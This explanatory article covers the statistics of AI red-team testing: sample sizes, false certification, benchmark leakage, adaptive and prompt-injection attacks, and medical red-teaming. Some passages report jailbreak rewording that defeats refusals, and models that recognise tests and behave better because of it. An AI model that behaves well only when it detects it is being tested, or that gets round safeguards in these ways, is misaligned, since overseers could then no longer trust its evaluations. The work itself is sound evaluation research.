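*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures how closely two well-known adversarial prompt sets resemble ordinary use. AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400, and both test whether a model will produce harmful material. The paper compares them with 9,089 opening messages sampled at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and language models.

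Kaur used two measures of similarity, one based on the words that prompts share and the other on numerical representations of their meaning. The adversarial prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real queries. Some gap is unsurprising, since prompts about harmful requests share a subject while ordinary users ask about many. On two further measures, which compare whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real queries. Kaur concludes from this that the two sets together don't represent ordinary use. The distance between them also makes it harder to accept Kaur's description of them as partly redundant samples from one narrow region.

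Kaur's logical point doesn't depend on these measurements. A test with no failures limits the plausible failure rate only on inputs like those in the test, unless somebody can justify an assumption connecting that rate to the rate in use. For example, the hospital assistant might refuse every request in AdvBench and still give bad advice whenever a patient mentions two drugs. Its failure rate in use would then depend on how often patients mention two drugs, which AdvBench was not meant to measure.

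Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited because LMSYS-Chat-1M represents ordinary use, and an adversarial set could be very unlike ordinary messages while closely resembling real attacks. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one. A hospital or law firm also learns little about its own users from the comparison, because people chatting with a general-purpose model ask different things than patients and tenants do.

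### Users who choose their inputs

The operational profile works when people send messages without regard to where the system is weak. Patients misspell "tablets" by accident, whether or not the assistant handles the misspelling well. But a person who wants a sick note without being sick may keep rewording the request until the assistant writes one, then pass the wording on to friends. Because the wording works, its use might grow from almost nobody in March to thousands of people in April, so there is no stable frequency to put in the table.

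Zhao accepts this limit. Attackers can adapt to a system's defences, so their inputs need not follow any profile. Security claims therefore need adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. Multiplying a jailbreak's success rate by last year's number of attempts would falsely reassure the hospital. The hospital would do better to ask what somebody could achieve with one success, and how quickly staff would notice. If only one brief in 10,000 contains hidden instructions, a lawyer can't conclude that the risk in an important case is one in 10,000, because the opponent decides which briefs to tamper with.

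A patient who writes "My doctor has already approved a higher dose" may have misunderstood the doctor or may be lying to get more of a drug. A hospital can estimate from its records how often patients make the honest mistake, but not how many people will try the lie once they learn that it works.

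## How many tests are needed to support a claim about failure rates

If the hospital draws its test messages at random from those its patients send, the assistant's failure rate on the test will differ from its failure rate in use only by chance. The third premise is that the hospital has run enough independent tests to make chance an unlikely explanation for a good score.

### What a clean result rules out

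An assistant that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *p*, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing one test and (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing *n* independent tests. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an assistant passes all 520 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. An assistant with a higher failure rate would pass all 520 less than 5% of the time. For *n* tests with no failures, the bound is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

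Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who read or publish reports of operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but a 3% death rate would be terrible for many operations.

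For a hospital with 1,000,000 messages a year, a 0.57% failure rate means about 5,700 bad drafts. The assistant in the earlier example, which produced 3,280 bad drafts a year, would have an 18% chance of completing 520 random tests without a failure.

If the test produces failures, a larger number replaces the 3, about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. For 30 failures in 1,000 tests, the upper bound is about 4%.

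### The chance that an unsafe assistant passes

The hospital can also choose a failure rate it would consider unsafe and calculate the probability that an assistant with that rate would pass on every prompt. Kaur calls this probability "false certification". If the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, the probability is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%, for a test set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The hospital would need 2,995 prompts to bring the probability below 5%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which gives a probability of 12%.

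Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research group at APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and recalculating the sample sizes and probabilities from the formulas gives the same results. Kaur assumes the failure rates because developers have published few measurements.

A clean result is more informative if a good assistant would be much more likely to produce it than a bad one. The likelihood ratio measures this:

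likelihood ratio = chance of a clean result if the assistant is unsafe ÷ chance of a clean result if it is acceptable

Suppose an unsafe assistant fails once in 1,000 messages and an acceptable one fails half as often. The unsafe assistant is then (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to pass all 520 tests. The hospital multiplies the odds that its assistant is unsafe by this ratio, so if it began with even odds, the probability that the assistant is unsafe falls from 50% to about 44%. If the failure rates were 1% and 0.5% instead, the ratio would be 0.073 and the probability would fall to about 7%.

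The table gives Kaur's sample sizes for the case where no test fails. The rows about odds compare the unsafe rate with a rate half as high.

| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
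| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each time the unsafe rate falls by a factor of ten, the hospital needs about ten times as many tests. The acceptable assistant's failure rate matters less. If it were zero, the hospital would need about half as many tests to change the odds by the same factor.

### How strong the evidence needs to be

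The strength of evidence that the hospital needs depends on what its mistakes would cost. It could deploy an unsafe assistant, or it could delay an acceptable one and leave patients waiting longer for replies. Kaur applies a standard rule from decision theory, which is to deploy only if

probability of unsafe × cost of deploying an unsafe assistant ≤ probability of acceptable × cost of a needless delay

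If the first mistake costs 100 times as much as the second, the odds that the assistant is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100. A hospital that begins with even odds therefore needs a test result that divides the odds by 100. In general:

required likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ (cost ratio × odds before the test)

With an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, this hospital needs 9,204 clean tests. If earlier evidence had already brought the odds down to 1 to 4, they would only have to fall by a further factor of 25, which takes 6,433 clean tests. People may disagree about the costs and the starting odds, but they can use the formula to see how much their disagreement affects the number of tests.

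The calculation allows only two possible failure rates, when the true rate could be anything. Using the 95% upper bound instead can lead to poor decisions, even though it seems cautious. Suppose the hospital's current software has a well-measured failure rate of 0.8%, and a new assistant has passed all 300 of its tests. The new assistant looks worse because its upper bound is 1%. But an assistant with a 0.8% failure rate would pass all 300 tests only 9% of the time, so the results favour the new one. Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, warn that comparing treatments with the rule of three can mix methods in this way.

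They also warn that combining several upper bounds makes the result more pessimistic. Suppose the hospital receives three equally common kinds of message and runs 1,000 tests on each with no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for each kind, so averaging the three gives 0.3% for the whole service. Treating the same results as 3,000 tests with no failures gives 0.1%.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using all the available information to judge how likely each possible failure rate is, then basing the decision on that whole range. They write, "It is better to be candid than conservative". For a new kind of software, though, the maker and the hospital may disagree widely about what the earlier information shows.

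### Where a modest test is enough

Kaur also argues against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. If the hospital were satisfied with ruling out failure rates around 1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts would be enough for the first three rows of the table, provided the prompts resembled its patients' messages. A 1% limit might be strict enough for a mild failure, such as a draft that is too long.

According to Kaur, when the unsafe rate is 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure by a factor of 1.4. Both results suggest that the assistant fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, because in 520 tests the lower rate should produce between two and three failures and the higher rate about five. When the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure counts against the assistant and is stronger evidence than a clean result.

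Comparing two products takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one product's failure rate. The hospital would need about 3,700 tests of each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 tests of each, the comparison detected that difference in only 23% of Kaur's simulations.

Skilled red teaming can provide strong evidence from very few trials. Suppose a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break this one, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). With ordinary prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 4,400 clean tests to reduce the odds as much. But if the team breaks 90% of unsafe assistants and 85% of acceptable ones, failing to break this one reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

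To know these percentages, the team has to try its methods on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes the results of such trials. The whole campaign also counts as one test, however many prompts the team sends, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

### Why related prompts count for less

The calculations above assume independent tests, but many test sets contain groups of related prompts. A tester might write 40 questions and have software produce 25 versions of each. If the assistant answers one version correctly, it will probably get the others right too, so these 1,000 prompts provide less information than 1,000 separate questions.

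The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would carry as much information. Survey statisticians estimate it as follows:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Every prompt counts in full if ρ is 0, but only the number of questions matters if ρ is 1, because all versions of a question then pass or fail together. With 25 versions of each question and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 1,000 prompts count as about 294 independent prompts.

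The earlier example of fifty questions in twenty wordings each shows how much the upper bound on the failure rate depends on the correlation. The bounds below come from applying the rule of three to the effective sample size.

| Correlation | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

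Kaur cautions that the effective sample size is only a rough guide here, since the formula describes how much an average varies, not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own failure rate. For 40 groups of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1, that model treats 1,000 results without a failure as equivalent to about 490 independent ones, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. The rough method gives 294 and 1%. Related prompts still count for less than independent ones, but the beta-binomial model reduces the sample size by a factor of about 2 instead of 3.4.

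If no prompt fails, the tester also can't see whether failures come in groups, and so has to estimate their correlation from an earlier version of the assistant or from a similar test that did produce failures.

### Failures per prompt and failures per response

A tester who sends each prompt several times can calculate two failure rates. The rate per prompt is the share of prompts that produced at least one bad response, and the rate per response is the share of all responses that were bad.

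The two rates, like worst-case and average-case accuracy, differ most when the bad responses are spread over many prompts. For a given rate per response, users who each ask once face the same average risk however the failures are spread. But if a few questions always get a wrong answer, all the risk falls on the people who ask them, and they won't get a right answer by asking again.

Kaur found a published example in the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 model. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of them were more harmful than a refusal. If one such response was enough to count a prompt as a failure, there could have been anywhere from 4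 to 20.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeated sampling can raise the share of prompts that get a harmful response. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They first took one response to each request with randomness in word choice switched off, then switched it on and sampled 10,000 responses to each. The share of requests with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

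The 74% counts requests that got Llama to comply at least once in 10,000 tries, so it doesn't mean that Llama usually complies. A request that works on average once in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of being counted. Such a request may still be useful to someone who can send it thousands of times, but it poses little risk to a patient who asks once.

With so many samples per request, even rare scoring mistakes can greatly inflate the measured failure rate. If the scorer wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harm even from a model that never produced any. The same scorer flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless Llama's harmless responses are easier to misjudge.

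### From a failure rate to a number of incidents

As with the hospital's yearly totals, the expected number of incidents is the number of responses times the failure rate per response. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million, so it produces an average of one harmful response a day. If failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one on any given day. If failures come in clusters, the average stays the same, but the hospital would have long periods with few or no incidents and occasional weeks with many.

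The same calculation gives the number of tests needed for a strict target. If the hospital can tolerate ten dangerous drafts a year among 1,000,000, it needs a rate of at most 1 in 100,000. To keep the chance of false certification below 5% at that rate, it would have to run 299,572 tests, check every draft, and find none dangerous.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used this calculation to compare two open models. This single-author preprint used 90 prompts on safety and security and sampled 100 responses to each. The expected numbers of failures per 100,000 responses depended heavily on the definition of failure:

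| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma fails about 4 times as often by the first definition, 11 times as often by the second and 2.5 times as often by the third. GPT-OSS-20B produced gibberish in 6% of its responses, which would irritate patients but might not endanger them. The totals apply only to 100,000 prompts like the 90 in the test, so a hospital would have to adjust them for its operational profile.

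Broadwater emphasises that the two models looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.978 and 0.989, when the test used only three responses per prompt. On Broadwater's scoring scale, the results from 100 responses correspond to about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Sampling more responses to the same prompts makes the average more precise, but it shouldn't push it in one direction. The drop from 0.978 to 0.88 is also too large to be likely by chance, so the two stages of the study probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how they combined the scores.

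### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in *n*, then *n* random tests will almost always show none, so the results can't be used to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They tried to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 from about 65,000 runs of very small models. The best methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the rare output more likely.

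Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to responses instead of inputs. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful responses more often, then reweight the results. They report that 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. A developer could use this method, but a hospital using the model through a supplier's service usually couldn't, because it can't access the internal activity. The estimate also applies only to one exact prompt, and the researchers found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

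A different approach is to extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test to the riskiest prompt in a much larger number. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this, mostly at Anthropic. Applied to 1,000 test prompts, it has five steps:

1. For each prompt, estimate the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. The tester can sample many responses or, if the behaviour is a particular sentence, calculate the probability that the model would write it.
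2. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). This keeps the prompts in the same order but spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and match each with the share of prompts at least that risky. The highest score goes with 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest with 1 in 100.
4. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back to a probability.

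Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 patient messages have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a dangerous draft, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The tenfold increase in messages shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest message in 10,000, and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. A tester who saw no dangerous draft in 1,000 messages could therefore predict that the riskiest of 100,000 messages would produce one about once in every 60 tries.

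The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line in step 4 is straight at the extreme end. When they plotted real results, many of the lines were roughly straight, but some were not.

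They tested the method mainly by forecasting whether now-superseded Claude models would give information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each subject, so the researchers could make forecasts from a few hundred queries and check them against tens of thousands. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 90,000 would elicit the information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all settings.

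Some of the remaining forecasts were very inaccurate. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. The probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Jones and colleagues worry most about underestimates, because these give developers a false sense of security. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adds that overestimates can cause false alarms or lead auditors to look in the wrong place.

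Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, such as a statement of which household products make chlorine gas. A model could give the same information in other words, so Angell and colleagues criticise such measures as hand-crafted proxies. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would work more than half the time. Sampling whole responses is closer to what a hospital would need, but it requires at least 100 responses to every query. A keyword search would also miss most bad medical advice, so a clinician or a more capable scorer would have to assess the responses.

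The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, by at most a factor of 1,000. They suggest building a representative test from past queries or a small trial, which might work for patients whose questions about tablets and scans change little from year to year. It wouldn't work for people who change their requests in response to the assistant's answers, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge, or for patients who ask about a drug released after the test.

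## Whether resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones

Even a large and representative test covers only prompts like those in it. The fourth premise is that a model that withstood the prompts in the test will also withstand prompts written later, including those written to defeat that model.

### Why a fixed test set loses value

Developers train models on large amounts of public text, so models trained after a test set is published may learn its questions and answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes this leakage from tuning, in which developers don't use the test items but train on similar examples or guess what the scorer rewards.

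To look for leaked test questions, researchers took four base models, which continue a piece of text and have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model some solved questions and a new one, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in one coding test, including a misspelling of "example", while a DeepSeek model reproduced 9%.

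When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. The lower score may understate the model's ability, because it could have solved some of those items unaided, or overstate it, because the model may have memorized items that it didn't reproduce. The 20 tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so they don't show how far adversarial sets have leaked.

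If some of the test prompts leaked before training, the hospital assistant's 970 passes out of 1,000 could understate how often it fails on new prompts. Suppose 600 of the prompts were public before the developer trained the model, and the assistant passed all of them. All 30 failures would then be among the 400 unpublished prompts, a failure rate of 7.5% on those prompts compared with 3% overall.

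Safety filters, which screen prompts before they reach the main model, show similar gaps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on public prompts and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall score classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest gap for any filter was 6.5 percentage points. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that one filter scored perfectly on a set that overlapped public data and zero on 200 unseen prompts.

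Neither result separates the effect of leakage from that of difficulty, because the new prompts may have been harder or of a different kind. Young's did differ in style from the public ones. A tester could separate the two effects by writing new prompts by the same method as the old ones, then checking that a model that had seen neither set scored about the same on both.

Test sets also become less useful as models improve. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that average accuracy on widely used safety tests has reached 99% in one testing framework. When scores are that high, it is hard to distinguish a good model from a better one, or either from a model that has memorised the answers.

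### Learning the wording of an attack

A developer may train the hospital assistant to refuse "Write me a sick note for the day I spent at the beach". The assistant could learn not to certify illnesses that didn't happen, or it could learn to refuse messages that mention sick notes and beaches. Either version would pass the original test, but the second might still write "a letter confirming that I was unwell on Tuesday" for the same patient, and it might refuse a patient who really did fall ill at the beach.

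Kaur calls refusing particular wordings "behavioral safety" and avoiding the harm itself "structural safety". AdvBench scores seem to reflect a good deal of behavioral safety. Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Intent Laundering* that rewording AdvBench's prompts without changing their intent raised the average attack success rate across ten models from about 4% to 88%. They also found that more than 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to others in the set, which makes the wording easier to learn.

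Resistance to known attacks sometimes carries over to new ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that its developers trained on threats from their customers' traffic. The filter scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on three published kinds of attack that were not in its training data. But those attacks were static and were not designed to defeat this filter.

### The gap between fixed and adaptive tests

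*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally shown attack success rates near zero.

A more recent comparison found a smaller gap. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested several defences against prompt injection on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. On average, the most successful attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive.

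The two averages come from different cases. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered only 40 that the researchers chose as vulnerable, because running every adaptive attack on all 420 would have taken too many resources. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the choice of cases. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 points.

He and colleagues also give some evidence that developers can train for broader resistance. They trained two models on a more varied collection of attacks and taught them to check whether each action served the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rate was below 4% on both models. The researchers tested their own defence, so a law firm should want an independent team to repeat the test.

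### What makes an adaptive test informative

An adaptive test can be too harsh to be useful. If a red team breaks every model it tests, a hospital cannot use that result to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to deploy. The test is informative only if the team succeeds more often against unsafe models than against acceptable ones.

The table extends Kaur's earlier example to show what the hospital learns when the team does break the assistant. The last two columns give the change in the odds that the assistant is unsafe, calculated from likelihood ratios as before.

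| Unsafe models broken | Acceptable models broken | If the team fails to break the assistant | If the team breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Odds divided by 9 | Odds multiplied by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Odds divided by 1.5 | Odds multiplied by 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | No change | No change |

A hospital can't tell which row applies from a report that gives only the 90%. Repeating a poor test doesn't help much either. Five independent, unsuccessful campaigns by the team in the second row would divide the odds by 7.6 (1.5⁵), which is still a smaller reduction than one unsuccessful campaign by the team in the first row would give.

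Unless the red team has tried its methods on models known to be unsafe, an unsuccessful campaign could mean either that the assistant is resistant or that the team isn't very good. Developers can create such models by training a fault into them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the term "model organisms" for models that researchers train to have a particular property so they can study it. The hospital's supplier might train a copy of the assistant to give way whenever a patient claims a doctor's approval, then see whether the red team discovers this. However, a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

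A handful of reference models gives only a rough estimate of the team's success rate. If the team breaks nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If the true rate is 55% and the team also breaks 10% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful campaign would only halve the odds that the tested model is unacceptable.

The success rate against acceptable models is harder to measure, because the team must first establish that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit instead. If the team breaks 90% of unsafe models and at most 30% of acceptable ones, an unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by at least seven (0.7/0.1).

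A whole campaign counts as one test, however many messages the team sends. To run a second test, the team has to start again with a different tester or a new random starting point, without using anything it learned the first time.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their scores were equivalent to picking the test from a pair of transcripts, one of each kind, 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, so the results don't show that they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

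The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, gave harmful requests to several open models that write out their reasoning. Depending on the model and the test set, the reasoning included remarks about being tested in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal units most associated with these remarks, the remarks almost disappeared and one model, QwQ-32B, refused less often.

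The model's remarks about being tested explained only 4–10% of the fall in refusals, and about half of the fall occurred because the same units contribute directly to refusing. The fall therefore may not mean that the model had refused because it recognised the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open models. However, a model might recognise a test without writing about it.

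Recognizing a prompt as a test can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests at least 24 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

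An unsafe assistant might recognise the test and behave well throughout, which limits how much a hospital can learn from a clean result. If the chance of this is 20%, an unsafe assistant has at least a 20% chance of a clean result. A clean result can then lower the odds that the assistant is unsafe by at most a factor of five, whether the test has 1,000 prompts or a million.

A red team's results can also look more informative than they are if the assistant can detect that it is being tested. Suppose the team breaks 90% of the reference models, but an unsafe assistant would detect half of all campaigns and behave well in those. The team's success rate against that assistant would be 45%, and an unsuccessful campaign would divide the odds that the assistant is unsafe by about 1.6 instead of nine. Testing with real patient messages, in the same software that patients use, would give the assistant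 fewer clues that it is being tested.

### Who might attack

How much the hospital or law firm should worry about new attacks depends on who supplies the text the model reads. A clinician who uses an internal tool to summarise records may phrase a request oddly, but she gains nothing by defeating the tool, so a sample of real requests tests it better than a collection of jailbreaks. The fourth premise matters little here, unless the records include letters or messages from outsiders, which could contain hidden instructions.

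A patient with a false belief isn't attacking the assistant, so a hospital can estimate the failure rate from real messages. A conversation is harder to test because, if the assistant corrects the patient and she argues back, each message depends on the last reply, as in adaptive testing. Even when nobody is hostile, the hospital may therefore need adaptive tests, such as those run by DAS, an automated system for testing medical models.

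The assumption that resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones matters most when an opposing party controls a document that the legal tool reads. The opponent may be able to subscribe to the same tool and test several versions of a brief before choosing one to send. The lawyer sees only that version. Even if the tool resisted every injection on a published list, that shows little about how it will handle this brief.

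He and colleagues point out that refusing is often the right response when the user is hostile, but not when the attack is in a document, because the user's request is still legitimate. Testers should therefore also report how often the tool completed the lawyer's task while under attack.

### Using fixed sets to compare versions

A fixed set can still show whether an update has made the assistant worse at something it used to handle. For this purpose, the prompts don't have to resemble future attacks, because the tester compares two versions on the same prompts.

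Suppose the old version passed 970 of 1,000 prompts and the new one passes 950. The new version fails 25 prompts that the old one passed and passes 5 that the old one failed. If the update had made no difference, the 30 changes would probably split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 times, assuming that the prompts are independent. The developer can also examine the 25 new failures to look for the cause.

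*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes a filter whose developers updated it six times, usually in response to a new threat. They tested each version on the threats it had already learned to catch. Its scores on the early threats stayed high through the last version.

Leakage can spoil this use too. If a developer trains the new version on the test prompts, that version may keep passing them while getting worse at similar ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends combining a stable set with hidden prompts that testers replace regularly, but warns that outsiders can't easily check a hidden test. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold such prompts and control access. A hospital could also keep messages that its assistant handled badly and rerun them after every update. If it sends them through a supplier's service, its contract should forbid the supplier to train on them.

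## What adversarial tests of medical language models have found

In one automated test, the typical language model answered a set of medical exam questions correctly, then got 94% of them wrong when an attacking program had up to five chances to change each one. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, July 2026) reports the result. The test used a system called Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic (DAS) red-teaming.

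Pan and colleagues tested 15 models on robustness, privacy, bias and hallucination (inventing false information), and added a sixteenth for some of the robustness tests. The versions with dates range from August 2024 (GPT-4o) to June 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Newer models have superseded all the commercial ones, but the method is still usable. The researchers put the cost of attacking 100 exam questions at $8 to $12, so a hospital could afford to repeat the test after every update.

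In 2024, Ness and colleagues used an earlier, similar system called MedFuzz, in which one language model edited exam questions until another changed its correct answer. MedFuzz is now mainly of historical interest because DAS makes more kinds of changes and tests newer models.

### How DAS changes an exam question

DAS starts from MedQA, the licensing-exam questions that Bedi and colleagues used in the "none of the other answers" study. It treats each model as follows:

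1. The model answers the original questions, and the researchers keep 100 that it gets right.
2. They replace the instruction that only one option is correct with one saying that more than one may be.
3. An attacking model chooses one or more of six changes and applies them to the original question.
4. If the tested model answers the changed question correctly, the attacker reads the reply and tries another change or combination, for up to five rounds.
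5. The first wrong answer ends the attack and counts as a failure.

Two physicians checked samples of the changed questions, and the last column gives the share they considered valid. In the two cases marked "about 100%", the researchers made that judgment instead.

| Change | Example | Correct answer afterwards | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer negation | "None of the options are correct" replaces the correct option | The new option | About 100% |
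| Question inversion | "Best follow-up medication" becomes "not best follow-up medication(s)" | All the other options | 96% |
| Impossible value | A body temperature of 48°C | A new option saying that the text contains impossible information | 97% |
| More options | Four or five options become eight or nine | Unchanged | 86% |
| Distracting story | An unrelated diagnosis in a relative or a pet | Unchanged | About 100% |
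| Biased framing | Three sentences favouring a wrong answer, for example because colleagues prefer it | Unchanged | 92%, on open-ended questions |

The first three changes test sensitivity, because the model has to change its answer, while the other three test whether it keeps its answer. The 94% figure combines all six, so it doesn't show which ability a model lacks.

Question inversion caused the most failures, with an average failure rate of 60%. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that models match surface patterns. But an inverted question requires the model to list every option that isn't the best one, and the scorer marks an incomplete list as wrong, so a model that understood the question but named only one unsuitable drug would also have failed.

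A few invalid questions also raise the failure rate more than the table suggests, because the attacker stops at the first answer that disagrees with the key. If 5% of changed questions had a wrong key, a model that never made a mistake would still fail on about 23% of questions over five rounds (1 − 0.95⁵). The attacking software rechecks each changed question, which may catch some of these errors. Even so, a very good model could have a failure rate of 20% on this test, but not 94%, or even the 69% of o4-mini, the most resistant model.

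### What the 94% depends on

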